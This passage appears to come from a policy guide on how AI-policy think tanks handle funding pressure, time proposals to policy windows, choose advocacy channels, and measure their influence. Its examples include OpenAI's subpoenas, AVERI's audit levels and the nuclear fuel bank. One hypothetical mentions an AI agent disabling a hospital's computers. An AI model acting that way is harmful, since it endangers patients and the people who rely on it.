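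The subpoena to Encode contained nine requests, which thezvi reprints in *OpenAI #15* while fiercely criticizing OpenAI. Several concerned contact with Musk or with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. One was for the identity of every funder, with the amount and date of each gift. Another was for all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy served the papers at his home during dinner, while the bill was still before the legislature. He called it intimidation under the pretext of an unrelated lawsuit, and said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the case by filing a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, so the company wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He described subpoenas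 as a routine step and the word "all" as standard language that lawyers later negotiate down. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments to align it with other standards.

Kwon's account explains the questions about Musk quite well. Encode had entered the lawsuit and, according to an article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, has received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. Kwon's account explains the request about SB 53 much less well, as it does similar requests to another non-profit about two other Californian bills. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, reported that a judge in the case was reconsidering an earlier ruling in OpenAI's favour after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain. The San Francisco Foundation had also told OpenAI months earlier that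 it had no relationship with Musk.

Whatever OpenAI intended, its subpoenas burdened small organisations. They also covered confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. When its founder, Tyler Johnston, then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused him, at least one because of the dispute. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A centre that plans to criticise a large company should buy insurance before it publishes and decide early which records it needs to keep.

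### Safeguards and what gets past them

The simplest safeguard against company influence is to refuse company money. IFP accepts nothing from corporations or foreign governments, so no company can threaten to withdraw a grant. But money made in technology can still reach it through a foundation. IFP lists Coefficient Giving as a funder, and its unpaid outside fellows and advisers may also work for donors. Matt Clancy of Coefficient, for example, is a non-resident senior fellow at IFP. This does not breach IFP's policy, which covers less than a reader might assume.

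How much a centre depends on a donor can matter more than the type of donor. A centre that spends $3 million a year would lose about 2 per cent of its budget if a company withdrew a $71,000 grant, but 80 per cent if a foundation withdrew $2.4 million. If the centre refuses the company grant but relies on the foundation, it removes only the smaller source of pressure.

For any donor with an interest in the results, a centre can write its publication rights into the grant agreement:

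- The centre decides what to conclude and whether to publish.
- The donor may see a draft only to correct facts, and has ten working days to do it.
- The donor cannot reclaim money because it dislikes a finding.
- The centre may disclose the donor's name, the sum and the agreement itself.

Clauses against direct interference can't oblige a donor to renew funding, so an analyst who knows the renewal date may still soften a paper. A firewall separates the people who raise money from those who choose and edit the work, but analysts may still soften papers if everyone in the office knows who the donors are. At a centre with six staff, the firewall hardly exists because the director does both jobs.

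Published donor lists help outsiders check for donor influence. The Institute for Progress names six foundations as examples of its donors but doesn't say how much they gave. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's list is more useful because it gives a range for each donor's contributions. The best lists give the exact amount and date of each grant and the project it paid for.

The law requires much less than that. An American charity has to publish an annual return with its income, spending and highest salaries, but can remove its donors' names. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian rule that made charities disclose their major donors to state officials, because it burdened freedom of association. Private foundations do have to publish their grants, so readers can trace part of a centre's income through those records, usually a year or more late. They can't trace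 a company's direct gifts this way, and for a gift from a donor-advised fund, the record shows the fund's manager rather than the donor. Witnesses at hearings in the House of Representatives have to disclose relevant money from the federal government and foreign governments, but not from companies.

Outside ratings put some pressure on centres to disclose more about their donors. In January 2025 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, rated 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks on how openly they report their donors. It rated nine as fully transparent and 23 as partly transparent, while 18 revealed nothing. The rating leaves out most of the new AI centres. It also measures only openness, so a centre funded entirely by one AI company could get full marks if it disclosed all of that money.

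A donor list also helps only readers who look for it. When NBC published a story by a Tarbell fellow, it told readers that Tarbell paid the reporter's salary and that the Future of Life Institute partly funded Tarbell. A centre can likewise disclose its funding on the first page of a report, in written testimony and in any email asking another group for its endorsement. Some readers will then dismiss sound work because of who paid for it, but this harms an honest centre less than having a journalist reveal the funding later.

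## Setting an agenda and getting it in front of decision-makers

Whether a government adopts an idea depends heavily on timing, which a centre rarely controls. The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known theory of that timing in a 1984 study of federal politics.

### Problems, proposals and politics

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains Kingdon's three streams, which run through government largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should address, often because of an accident or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, analysts, academics and civil servants work out proposals. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and changes in public mood affect what politicians want to do. A policy window is a short period when the three streams come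 together.

Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's computers a few months before an election. Ministers suddenly want a law on AI accidents, and voters would reward them for one. If someone has already worked out how companies should report accidents, to whom and with what penalties, ministers can adopt that plan. Otherwise they will probably announce an inquiry, and by the time it finishes they will be busy with something else.

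In Kingdon's account, supporters of a policy solution usually have it ready first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes his warning that once a window of opportunity opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Attention can shift within days, but a proposal for a major change may need years of criticism and amendment, which Kingdon called softening up, before enough people accept it. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone has used them.

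A centre needs finished proposals before anyone asks for them. A finished proposal states which body has to act, under what legal power and at what likely cost, and gives the exact wording. People who would have to carry it out have already criticised it. Most proposals will wait years for a policy window, a period when decision-makers are ready to act on the subject, so it helps to have several. If a proposal has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a window in any year, a centre with only that proposal should expect to wait about ten years. With five such proposals on unrelated subjects, it has a 41 per cent chance each year that at least one will meet a window.

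Some windows are easy to predict. One study of Canada that Cairney cites found that elections opened them most often. In Washington, Congress has to pass certain bills on a regular schedule, and Stapp's *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (Institute for Progress, 2024) recommends fitting proposals into them. Senator Joe Manchin failed to get a large reform of building permits into three bills, but smaller changes to permits became law in June 2023 as part of a deal on the federal debt limit. *The Appropriations Playbook* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) recommends the annual spending bills, partly because they involve fewer people. Two committees make most of the decisions on them, while other bills may go to any of 19 committees in the House or 15 in the Senate.

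Kingdon's theory is better at explaining past laws than at predicting when the next window will open, and its concepts are loose enough to fit many stories. It also describes a very large government, in which advocates could do little more than wait, like "surfers waiting for the big wave". Later studies found that individuals could do more in cities and other small governments. Advocates can also try venue shopping, which means taking a proposal to a different body when the first is unsympathetic. For example, a centre that can't get an audit law through Congress might try a state legislature.

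A crisis does not always open a policy window. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, whom Signé cites, found that this depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Other scholars have added a second window, in which politicians who have put an issue on the agenda bargain over whether to adopt a particular policy. A centre that stops work after a successful hearing will miss the chance to influence that bargaining.

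### What each channel costs and whom it reaches

The table gives rough estimates for a small American centre. Staff time costs about $9,000 a week, which is AVERI's planned spending per employee.

| Channel | Rough cost | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Long report | 3 to 12 months of one analyst's time, or $120,000 to $460,000 | Specialists, journalists and other centres |
| Short memo | 1 to 3 weeks, or $9,000 to $27,000 | Officials and legislators' staff who already work on the subject |
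| Private briefing | 1 to 3 days with preparation, or $2,000 to $5,000 | A handful of staff or officials |
| Draft legislation | 2 to 8 weeks, or $18,000 to $72,000, plus a specialist lawyer | The staff who write the bill |
| Testimony | 1 to 2 weeks, or $9,000 to $18,000 | Committee members and reporters |
| Technical help to an agency | Weeks or months, at $9,000 a week | Civil servants who write rules or carry them out |
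| Press work | An hour for an interview, or about $460,000 a year for a full-time press officer | The public, and politicians who follow the news |
| Litigation | Tens of thousands of dollars for a brief in someone else's case, often millions for a case of its own | Judges, and everyone whom the ruling binds |
| Coalition | An hour to sign a letter, or about $90,000 a year for someone to run it one day a week | Politicians who want to see broad support |

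Memos and other cheaper channels can draw on a long report, and an official who doubts a claim in a memo can check the report behind it. *Investing in Ideas Influencing Policy* (2023), the Philanthropy Roundtable's guide for donors, points out that opportunities to influence policy can arise for old findings as well as new ones. But few officials have time to read a paper in academic form. A researcher who had worked at the State Department told the newsletter Policy Unstuck that they had never seen a table of statistical results there.

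Memos are quick enough to write in batches. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Studies Policy Accelerator* (2022), a joint project with IFP, 18 contributors wrote memos over seven weeks and revised them with advice from experienced policymakers.

Private briefings reach few people, but those people can be influential. Stapp told the writer Richard Hanania in 2022 that the most important people to talk to in Congress are the staff of committees and party leaders, who control the text of major bills. These staff work long hours and need help, so a centre that shares their goals can offer them a "legislative subsidy" of free expertise and time. The Center for AI Policy also relied heavily on meetings with congressional staff.

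Draft text saves those staff more work than a memo does. It is also easier to get wrong, because each clause of a bill may refer to several others, so Stapp values colleagues who used to write bills professionally. Other parts of government need drafts too, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* advises finding out which document officials must produce before a policy can take effect. A new federal regulation, for example, requires a published draft, a public comment period and a final rule.

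Testimony puts a centre's opinion on the public record. Committee staff choose the witnesses, often to support a position their chair already holds, so an invitation usually follows earlier briefings. Agencies can be more open to advice, especially when they have a task they don't know how to do. In its AI Action Plan, the federal government told the Labor Department to better measure AI's effects on work. GovAI researchers then suggested how to do this, and the department could act on their advice without a vote in Congress.

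Press coverage can help put a subject on the agenda, but some subjects benefit more than others. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff which found that social media attention to AI influenced Congress when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. Too much coverage can also hurt. Stapp wants congressional staff to have heard of an idea and to think their party likes it, but he doesn't want it on cable news, where one party's support gives the other a reason to oppose it.

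A lawsuit can force a decision that politicians would rather avoid. However, the centre has little control over the case because the judge sets the timetable, and a defeat can set a precedent that harms other people with the same problem. Filing a brief in someone else's case is much cheaper and less risky, but the centre can't choose the legal question.

Coalitions persuade politicians by their breadth. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that 55 organisations, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools, backed New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for companies that build the most advanced AI. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched in September 2026, has a much broader purpose. Its more than 50 member organisations come from four continents and include the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital and the Future of Life Institute. They plan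 to coordinate policy work, design AI systems, bring together countries other than the United States and China, test campaign messages and create demand for better products.

The RAISE coalition had a single bill to support. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's members share a broader goal, that AI be "safe, democratized, and fair", which organisations can agree on while disagreeing about almost any particular law. The Omidyar Network, one of the five bodies on the Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee, also funds work on AI, so members who hope for a grant have a reason not to disagree with the network.

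### Authors who sell their own proposals

In April 2026 Caleb Watney of IFP and Max Bodach, FAI's executive vice president, discussed on the ChinaTalk podcast what newer Washington think tanks do differently. They described a method in which the person who writes a proposal also promotes it, which is how Stapp wanted jobs at IFP to work. The think tank judges itself by its counterfactual impact on policy and doesn't count publishing a report as success.

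An author who attends a meeting can answer a staff member's question immediately, find out which clause the committee's chair dislikes, and send new wording that evening. At an institute with a separate government relations department, the question may reach the author through a colleague who doesn't fully understand it. Authors who present their own work to officials also learn what officials need and can choose their next subject accordingly.

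The Institute for Progress says on its website that it tries not to measure success by how many papers it produces. Stapp told Hanania that one reason other think tanks do is that foundation staff have to show their managers what a grant produced, and papers and webinars are easier to show than a changed law. He thought webinars were overrated, and he didn't want to promise a 40-page paper a year in advance when Congress might have no use for it by then.

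This method has drawbacks too. An analyst who spends two days a week in meetings has only three left for research. Some excellent researchers are poor at persuading people, and a centre that wants both skills in one person won't hire them. When an author leaves, the centre loses both the expertise and the contacts. A person who has spent a year promoting a proposal will also find it hard to publish evidence against it. Unlike a paper, quiet help with a clause in a spending bill leaves little for outsiders to check, so donors have to take the centre's word for it.

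### The case for slower work

Many of the ideas that fast-moving centres promote come from slower research. The Niskanen Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits the Washington think tank's long essays with seeding the abundance agenda, a movement to make it easier to build homes, power lines and other things people need. Niskanen has an interest in claiming the credit, and many others wrote about the subject. But the claim fits Kingdon's theory, in which specialists argue over an idea for years before politicians take it up.

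Some questions also need more work than a memo allows. In December 2025 GovAI's Luca Righetti published a report on what tests of an AI model's biological abilities imply about the risk of an attack. He considered a case in which AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five expert forecasters reviewed the report and gave similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain. Officials deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release need estimates like this, and a centre that mostly edits bills would not be able to provide them.

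Slow work on AI can go out of date before anyone uses it. Another GovAI project asked experts when AI models would reach certain biological abilities, and found that models already had some that the experts did not expect until after 2030. Research on methods, such as Righetti's way of estimating risk from test results, should stay useful longer than research on what current models can do. A small centre could reasonably excuse one or two researchers from meetings to work on methods, and have everyone else promote their own proposals.

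### Working with both parties or with one

IFP works with both parties. The ChinaTalk episode's summary describes this as pulling the rope sideways, or pushing policy in a direction neither side is resisting. The approach suits the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. According to Stapp's 2024 article, since 1981 one party has held the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats only once, for seven months in 2009 and 2010. A centre with friends in both parties also keeps some influence when power changes hands. But it has to avoid many of the most bitter disputes or treat them very carefully, and neither party feels bound to defend its ideas.

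The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and took its present name in 2023, has its base on the right. It can argue for a policy in conservative terms and recommend people to a Republican administration, which is a great advantage while Republicans hold the White House, but it will have less access under a Democratic president. It also has to hold together a broad group of conservatives, some of whom want to leave AI companies alone while others distrust them.

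Alex Bores is trying something similar among Democrats. As a member of New York's state assembly, he co-wrote the RAISE Act, and in 2026 he ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president helps to finance, spent more than $7.6 million against him. A group with $20 million from Anthropic spent money to support him, but he lost. On 15 September he launched Who Decides, a non-profit that had already raised $10 million and aims to raise another $20 million in 2027. It works in 11 closely contested states through organisations that Democrats already trust, and helps them develop their own AI policies around a shared minimum.

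Bores told Gioino that even the questions about AI were still "up for grabs", so Who Decides could help shape the party's position before it is settled. He had heard from seven major presidential candidates since his defeat. Another 16 members of Congress had contacted him in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which suggests the resignation had created an opportunity to influence policy.

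Everyone who had contacted Bores by then was a Democrat. If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, Republican politicians may oppose it for that reason, even though many of their voters want it. In a survey in early 2026, 53 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Bores says he would listen to anyone, but an organisation built to unite one party will find it hard to win over the other.

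Centres with different positions can still help each other. FAI's head, Zachary Graves, sits on IFP's board. Stapp told Hanania that congressional staff take more notice when several organisations recommend the same thing. A Republican office can hear the case for a bill from FAI while a Democratic office hears it from another organisation.

### Fellowships and former fellows in government

A centre can also train people who later make the decisions or advise those who do. Its former fellows know whom to call, and they may have learned to see problems as its researchers do. In GovAI's 2025 annual report, its director wrote that a record 74 people took part in its full-time, three-month fellowship in London and Washington that year, though the report elsewhere gives a figure of 81 fellows. GovAI received 18,000 applications, so it accepted fewer than one in 200.

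People from GovAI's programmes have gone on to work in the US Senate, Britain's AI Security Institute, AI companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and think tanks including FAI. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, but that figure includes jobs at companies and non-profits, so it doesn't show how many work in government. It also doesn't show how much the fellowship helped, because people who win such competitive places would often have found good jobs anyway. GovAI could learn more about the fellowship's effect by also tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected.

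A secondment gets someone into government sooner. GovAI has lent staff to Britain's technology ministry and to the OECD, which advises mostly rich countries on policy. Short courses can reach people who already have government jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2025* (2025) announced a part-time, six-week AI fellowship for conservatives who work on policy in Washington. GovAI planned a remote course for congressional and executive-branch staff in autumn 2026.

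ChinaTalk's *Doing Big Things in Policy*, a podcast episode about the Horizon fellowship, describes the job of a policy expert in government as drawing on other people's expertise. A Senate aide may have to cover a dozen subjects in a week, so the aide's choice of which outside experts to call matters a great deal. Former fellows can therefore be valuable to a centre even if they never promote its proposals, and critics care who pays for the training for the same reason.

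A centre cannot control where its people go next. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) announced that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, was leaving for OpenAI, which now benefits from his contacts.

### AVERI's four levels of audit

AVERI's launch paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines the independent audits that Miles Brundage had called for. In an audit, outsiders with secure access to confidential information check an AI company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper also sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how long the audit lasts, how much the auditors can see and how confident they can be in the result.

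At Level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and with limited access. Kahn compared this with the outside testing that leading companies already pay for. Levels 2 and 3 are progressively more demanding. At Level 4, auditors would check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tried to deceive them. AVERI wants this level to be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

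The levels make demands for independent audits more precise. A legislator or insurer could ask for Level 2 in a single line, and a company that boasted about its audit would have to say which level it had reached.

Brundage told Kahn that large customers, insurers, investors, regulators or an international agreement might require audits, so he did not rely on Congress to do it. This is venue shopping that extends beyond government. One of AVERI's donors, a specialist insurer, was already writing standards for AI companies.

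By September 2026, AI audits were on the policy agenda. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covered plans from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry. The White House then included independent assessments in an accord on AI. In November, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord had a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may conduct them.

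AVERI's plan also has rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own systems or choose who does. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, objects in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* to schemes that redefine what makes an auditor independent or a report credible. Auditors already have an international standard for both, ISAE 3000. This is a good argument against writing new rules on independence, but a general standard can't settle how much of an unreleased model an auditor needs to see. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

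The four levels are still a proposal, and no standards body appears to have published a draft standard based on them. A draft would have to specify which records the auditors see, how many days they get, which tests they run and who may do the work, in enough detail that two teams auditing the same company would reach the same result. Brundage told Kahn he hoped to have audits in place before a crisis. If a crisis comes first, legislators will probably use whichever text is ready, which may not be AVERI's.

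## Measuring whether a think tank changed anything

If Congress requires independent audits of AI companies, AVERI, the centres with rival plans and the insurers who wrote audit standards will all be able to claim some of the credit. The officials who made the decision can seldom establish who influenced them. A minister may prefer to credit her own judgement, and may not remember which of many memos changed her mind. A centre has reason to exaggerate its influence, because its next grant may depend on it. Some centres, however, hide their influence so that a senator can take credit for a clause they wrote. Public claims can therefore overstate or understate a centre's influence, although donors mostly hear claims that overstate it.

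Even a complete record of events may not show how to divide the credit between centres. Suppose a bill needs three more votes, and three centres each win over one senator. The bill fails without all three, so each centre's counterfactual impact is the whole law. Now suppose three centres send a committee similar reports, any one of which would have persuaded it. Removing one report changes nothing, so no centre has any counterfactual impact, although together they changed the result. A donor who funds all three has to judge them as a group, because adding up their separate impacts would count the law three times in the first case and give no credit for the committee's decision in the second.

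### Outputs, uptake, decisions and effects

Claims of influence are easier to check once the kind of change is clear. The example in the table is a centre that wants AI companies to report serious accidents.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | What the centre produces | A paper with draft reporting rules | Counts of papers, briefings and readers |
| Uptake | Decision-makers use the work | A committee cites the paper or copies a paragraph | Citations, invitations to testify, matching text |
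| Decision | A government or company acts differently | Ministers adopt the reporting rule | The law itself, compared with what would probably have passed anyway |
| Effect | People's lives change | A company fixes a fault that a competitor reported | Accident figures, often years later |

A centre has almost complete control over its outputs but hardly any over their effects, and success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A committee can cite a paper to support a bill it has already written, as Bertelli and Wenger's theory of legislators' demand for research would predict. A reporting law can pass but have little effect because nobody reads the forms submitted under it.

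### What citations and testimony show

The largest study of uptake is *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026). It traces citations among about 2 million documents that more than 200 American think tanks and 100 government bodies published from 1998 to 2021. Government bodies mostly cited one another when using documents that cite no scientific publications. For documents that cite at least one, they turned to think tanks more than to any other source, and this pattern was especially strong in Congress.

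Committees also cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. A think tank's citations can therefore jump after an election because the majority changed, without any change in the quality of its work.

Kim and colleagues found that think tanks which often cited science were cited more by other think tanks, whatever their politics. Documents that used science were also less likely to cite their own side. The shift was mostly towards bodies without a clear ideology, such as RAND, rather than towards opponents. These are associations, and less contentious subjects may simply attract more science. A single scientific citation is also a weak test of whether a document uses science, and the data record who cited whom, not whether they described the work correctly.

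Members of Congress cite the more extreme think tanks more often in floor speeches, while committees call the more moderate ones to testify more often. Speeches and hearings therefore measure different things, and a centre can raise its count of citations in speeches by moving towards an extreme. In LegBranch's comparison of the six largest party-aligned think tanks, committees were more likely to call the think tanks' experts on subjects that divided the parties more. A committee may invite an expert because it needs a witness for each side of a dispute, so a donor can learn little from the invitation about whether the testimony changed anyone's mind.

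Think tanks that gain attention can also lose trust. Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, drew on 135 interviews with people at think tanks and at organizations that fund or use them, a survey of congressional staff and journalists, and case studies of health, telecommunications and tax debates. The number of American think tanks had more than quadrupled since the 1970s, but their influence had not grown in proportion. Rich found that many had lost credibility with officials because of their known leanings and aggressive self-promotion. Interviews are a good way to learn whom officials trust, but they are weak evidence of what caused a vote. The cases also ended in 2001.

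### Free-market think tanks in the American states

To study decisions, researchers need many governments that make similar choices, such as the American states. Leeson, Ryan and Williamson (2012), in *Think tanks*, examined 51 free-market think tanks in 45 states from 1997 to 2009. They measured think tank activity in each state by yearly spending, which averaged about ten cents per resident. They looked at eight policies that these think tanks hoped to change: the sales tax, the lowest and highest income tax rates, total state spending, spending on education and on welfare, and the number and pay of state employees.

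In words, their equation was:

*policy in a state and year = constant + b × think tank spending some years earlier + an adjustment for the state + an adjustment for the year + error*

The state adjustment removes permanent differences between states, such as Wyoming always being more conservative than Vermont. The year adjustment removes changes that affected every state, such as a recession. With both adjustments made, *b* measures whether policy moved in a state after its think tanks spent more than usual. Because nobody knows how long a think tank needs to affect policy, Leeson and colleagues tried delays of one, two, three and four years.

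That produced 32 estimates of *b*, of which only two were statistically significant. Both were for the sales tax, and they had opposite signs. At the loosest threshold in the study, chance alone would produce about three significant results in 32. The stronger of the two implies that an average level of think tank spending was associated with a sales tax about 0.09 percentage points lower a year later. The average rate was 4.76 per cent. The link with lower sales taxes became more consistent when the researchers controlled for state income and Republican strength, but they still considered it weak.

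Donations to state politicians were more closely linked to policy. Money from tax groups was significantly linked to policy in eight of 32 estimates, and money from conservative groups in seven. Leeson and colleagues suggest that lobby groups can press for a policy directly, while charities have to persuade people of their ideas, which is slower. However, donors also give to candidates who are already winning, and some results are odd, such as one estimate in which more money from tax groups went with higher spending on education.

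The study could detect only very large effects, so it can't show that think tanks have no effect on policy. Given the uncertainty in its first estimate for total state spending, an average state's think tanks would have had to cut that spending by about $100 per resident, or 2 per cent, for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. The study would have missed a cut of $1 per resident, even though such a cut would have been worth ten times what the think tanks spent.

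The results for public attitudes seemed more encouraging. In states with higher think tank spending from 1997 to 2002, residents had more market-friendly attitudes to welfare and government intervention from 2003 to 2008. Spending accounted for 15 per cent of the differences between states in attitudes to welfare and 21 per cent in attitudes to government intervention. It had no significant link with attitudes to tax or with an overall index. Leeson and colleagues think that any influence think tanks have may work through public opinion over decades.

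This part of the study has the weaker design. Opinions changed too little from year to year for the researchers to compare each state with itself, so they compared 35 to 40 states with one another, without controlling for other factors. Donors may have set up larger think tanks where people already liked markets. The researchers couldn't find a way to rule this out, and they warn against reading any of their results as cause and effect.

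### Tracing the nuclear fuel bank

Process tracing examines one decision in detail. An investigator writes out the chain of events that should connect a centre's work to the decision, then asks what evidence each link should have left if the work influenced the decision, and what should exist if something else caused it. Some evidence can rule out a claim but can't prove it. A paper that came out after the minister decided can't have influenced her, but one that came out earlier may not have influenced her either. Political scientists call this a hoop test, since the claim has to get through it to survive. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports the claim, but its absence proves little. An example is an email in which the minister's adviser says that the paper changed the plan, which most people would never write even if it were true.

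The international nuclear fuel bank is a good practice case because its result is easy to see. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in a warehouse in Kazakhstan. Most nuclear power stations run on such uranium, but the plants that produce it can also make material for weapons. The bank sells fuel to countries whose normal supply fails, so that they have less reason to build their own plants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce the dangers of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, claims a large part in creating the bank, and its claim has five steps.

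1. NTI made a conditional offer. In September 2006 its co-chairman, the former senator Sam Nunn, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. Within two years, member states had to add $100 million in money or uranium, and the agency had to approve the reserve. The IAEA published these terms at the time, so NTI can't have adjusted them later to fit the result.
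2. Governments paid. President Bush signed a law containing $50 million for the bank on 26 December 2007, according to World Nuclear News' *Funding brings international fuel bank closer*. Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union followed. Kuwait's $10 million in March 2009 met the condition and brought the total, with NTI's money, to about $157 million by NTI's count. The best evidence for this step comes from outside NTI. NNSA (2008), the American nuclear security agency, described the governments' contributions as money that NTI's conditional grant would match.
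3. The deadline kept up the pressure. NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* says that without one, countries would have felt no pressure to act. Only NTI vouches for this, and the deadline was soft. Buffett extended it three times, by a year each time, and about $42 million of the governments' $107 million came after the original date.
4. The agency's board approved the bank. On 3 December 2010, 28 members voted in favour and none against, with six abstentions and one absence. NTI's president and a vice-president had spent months meeting undecided delegations. But the United States and other contributing countries were pressing for the bank too, and NTI's account names no country that changed its vote after one of these meetings.
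5. Kazakhstan opened the bank. It was the only country to offer a site. Agreeing the terms took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf (2015), a former coordinator of the project at the agency, blamed on both sides' inexperience and on the agency's demands. The uranium arrived in October and December 2019, according to the IAEA, 13 years after Nunn's offer.

The American contribution equalled NTI's, which is further evidence that NTI's offer shaped the sum. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that it did, and gives Congress a one-in-two chance of choosing $50 million if the offer influenced it and a one-in-ten chance if it did not. The match is then five times as likely if the offer influenced Congress, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83 per cent. But $50 million is a round number that Congress might have chosen anyway. If the chance of that was one in four,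 the odds rise only to 2:1, or 67 per cent.

Concern about Iran, rather than NTI's offer, could explain why the House of Representatives approved a $50 million bill for a fuel bank in 2007. The Electricity Forum's *House approves 50 million dollar fund to create international nuclear fuel bank* says that the bill targeted Iran, which was defending its enrichment programme by pointing to unreliable foreign supplies. World Nuclear News' *USA positive on international fuel banks* describes the bill's sponsor, Tom Lantos, as following the agency's lead, and does not credit NTI. Both explanations can be partly true, since Iran gave Congress a reason to want a fuel bank and NTI's offer provided a specific sum to contribute and a partner.

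The idea was also much older than NTI. President Eisenhower proposed a bank of nuclear material in 1953, and the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach to nuclear fuel in 2003. Rauf counts some 12 proposals over the following four years. Russia's plan for its own reserve went to the agency's board at the same June 2009 meeting as the fuel bank (Goldschmidt 2009). The Russian reserve opened in 2010, and Britain and the United States each started a supply guarantee in 2011. Without NTI, countries would very probably have had some kind of backup. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that NTI's offer made it considerably more likely that the agency would own a bank itself, or brought that bank forward by some years.

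In September 2010, Nunn wrote to Buffett that the odds of a breakthrough that year were 60–40. This forecast is unusually useful evidence because it shows how uncertain the decision was before the vote, and people tend to see a decision as inevitable once it has happened.

The bank's effect is much harder to trace than the decision to create it. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024) reported that nobody had asked for any of the bank's fuel by August 2024. NTI had said from the start that the fuel might go unused and that this would not matter, because the bank succeeds if a country feels secure enough not to enrich uranium. That is reasonable, since insurance can be useful even if nobody makes a claim. But the lack of requests doesn't show whether the bank reassured any country. Better evidence would be a government record showing that a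 country dropped an enrichment plan because the bank existed.

The United Arab Emirates has ruled out enrichment, but its ambassador described its contribution to the bank as a result of that policy, not its cause. Iran was still negotiating with the United States over its uranium stockpile in June 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center*. The bank's final terms may also have weakened its effect. NTI originally wanted to supply only countries that gave up fuel-making plants, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Transparency in the Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, but the bank has no such condition.

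Few think tanks can offer $50 million, so the case is more informative about conditional money than about research. But any centre can copy NTI's record-keeping. It can publish its proposal with a date, write down the odds before a vote, and save the emails in which officials ask for drafts. An outside investigator can then interview the officials, including some who opposed the proposal and have no reason to flatter the centre.

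### The tenfold estimate for the Center for Global Development

A donor needs to judge a whole centre, including its failures. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Global Development* (2016) attempted this for CGD, the Washington think tank launched with a pledge from Ed Scott. CGD had spent about $150 million in 15 years, and Open Philanthropy estimated that the centre's work had produced at least ten times as much value for the world's poor. The estimate helped justify a $3 million grant for general support.

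Open Philanthropy examined five cases. It chose four from CGD's own list of successes because their benefits looked large and CGD's role looked clear, and it added a more recent case.

| Case | CGD's part, in Open Philanthropy's judgement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| High rice prices, 2008 | Its research directly influenced the American decision to let Japan re-export stored rice | Perhaps $1 billion to consumers, at a similar cost to producers |
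| Nigerian debt relief | The deal was unlikely to have happened then without CGD | About $1.5 billion |
| A $1.5 billion promise to buy vaccines | CGD designed the method, and the scheme would not have happened without it | Unclear whether the benefits justified the cost |
| The African Development Bank's move towards infrastructure | Plausible, but Open Philanthropy couldn't confirm it | Unknown |
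| Power Africa, an American electricity programme | It helped to shape the programme | Unknown |

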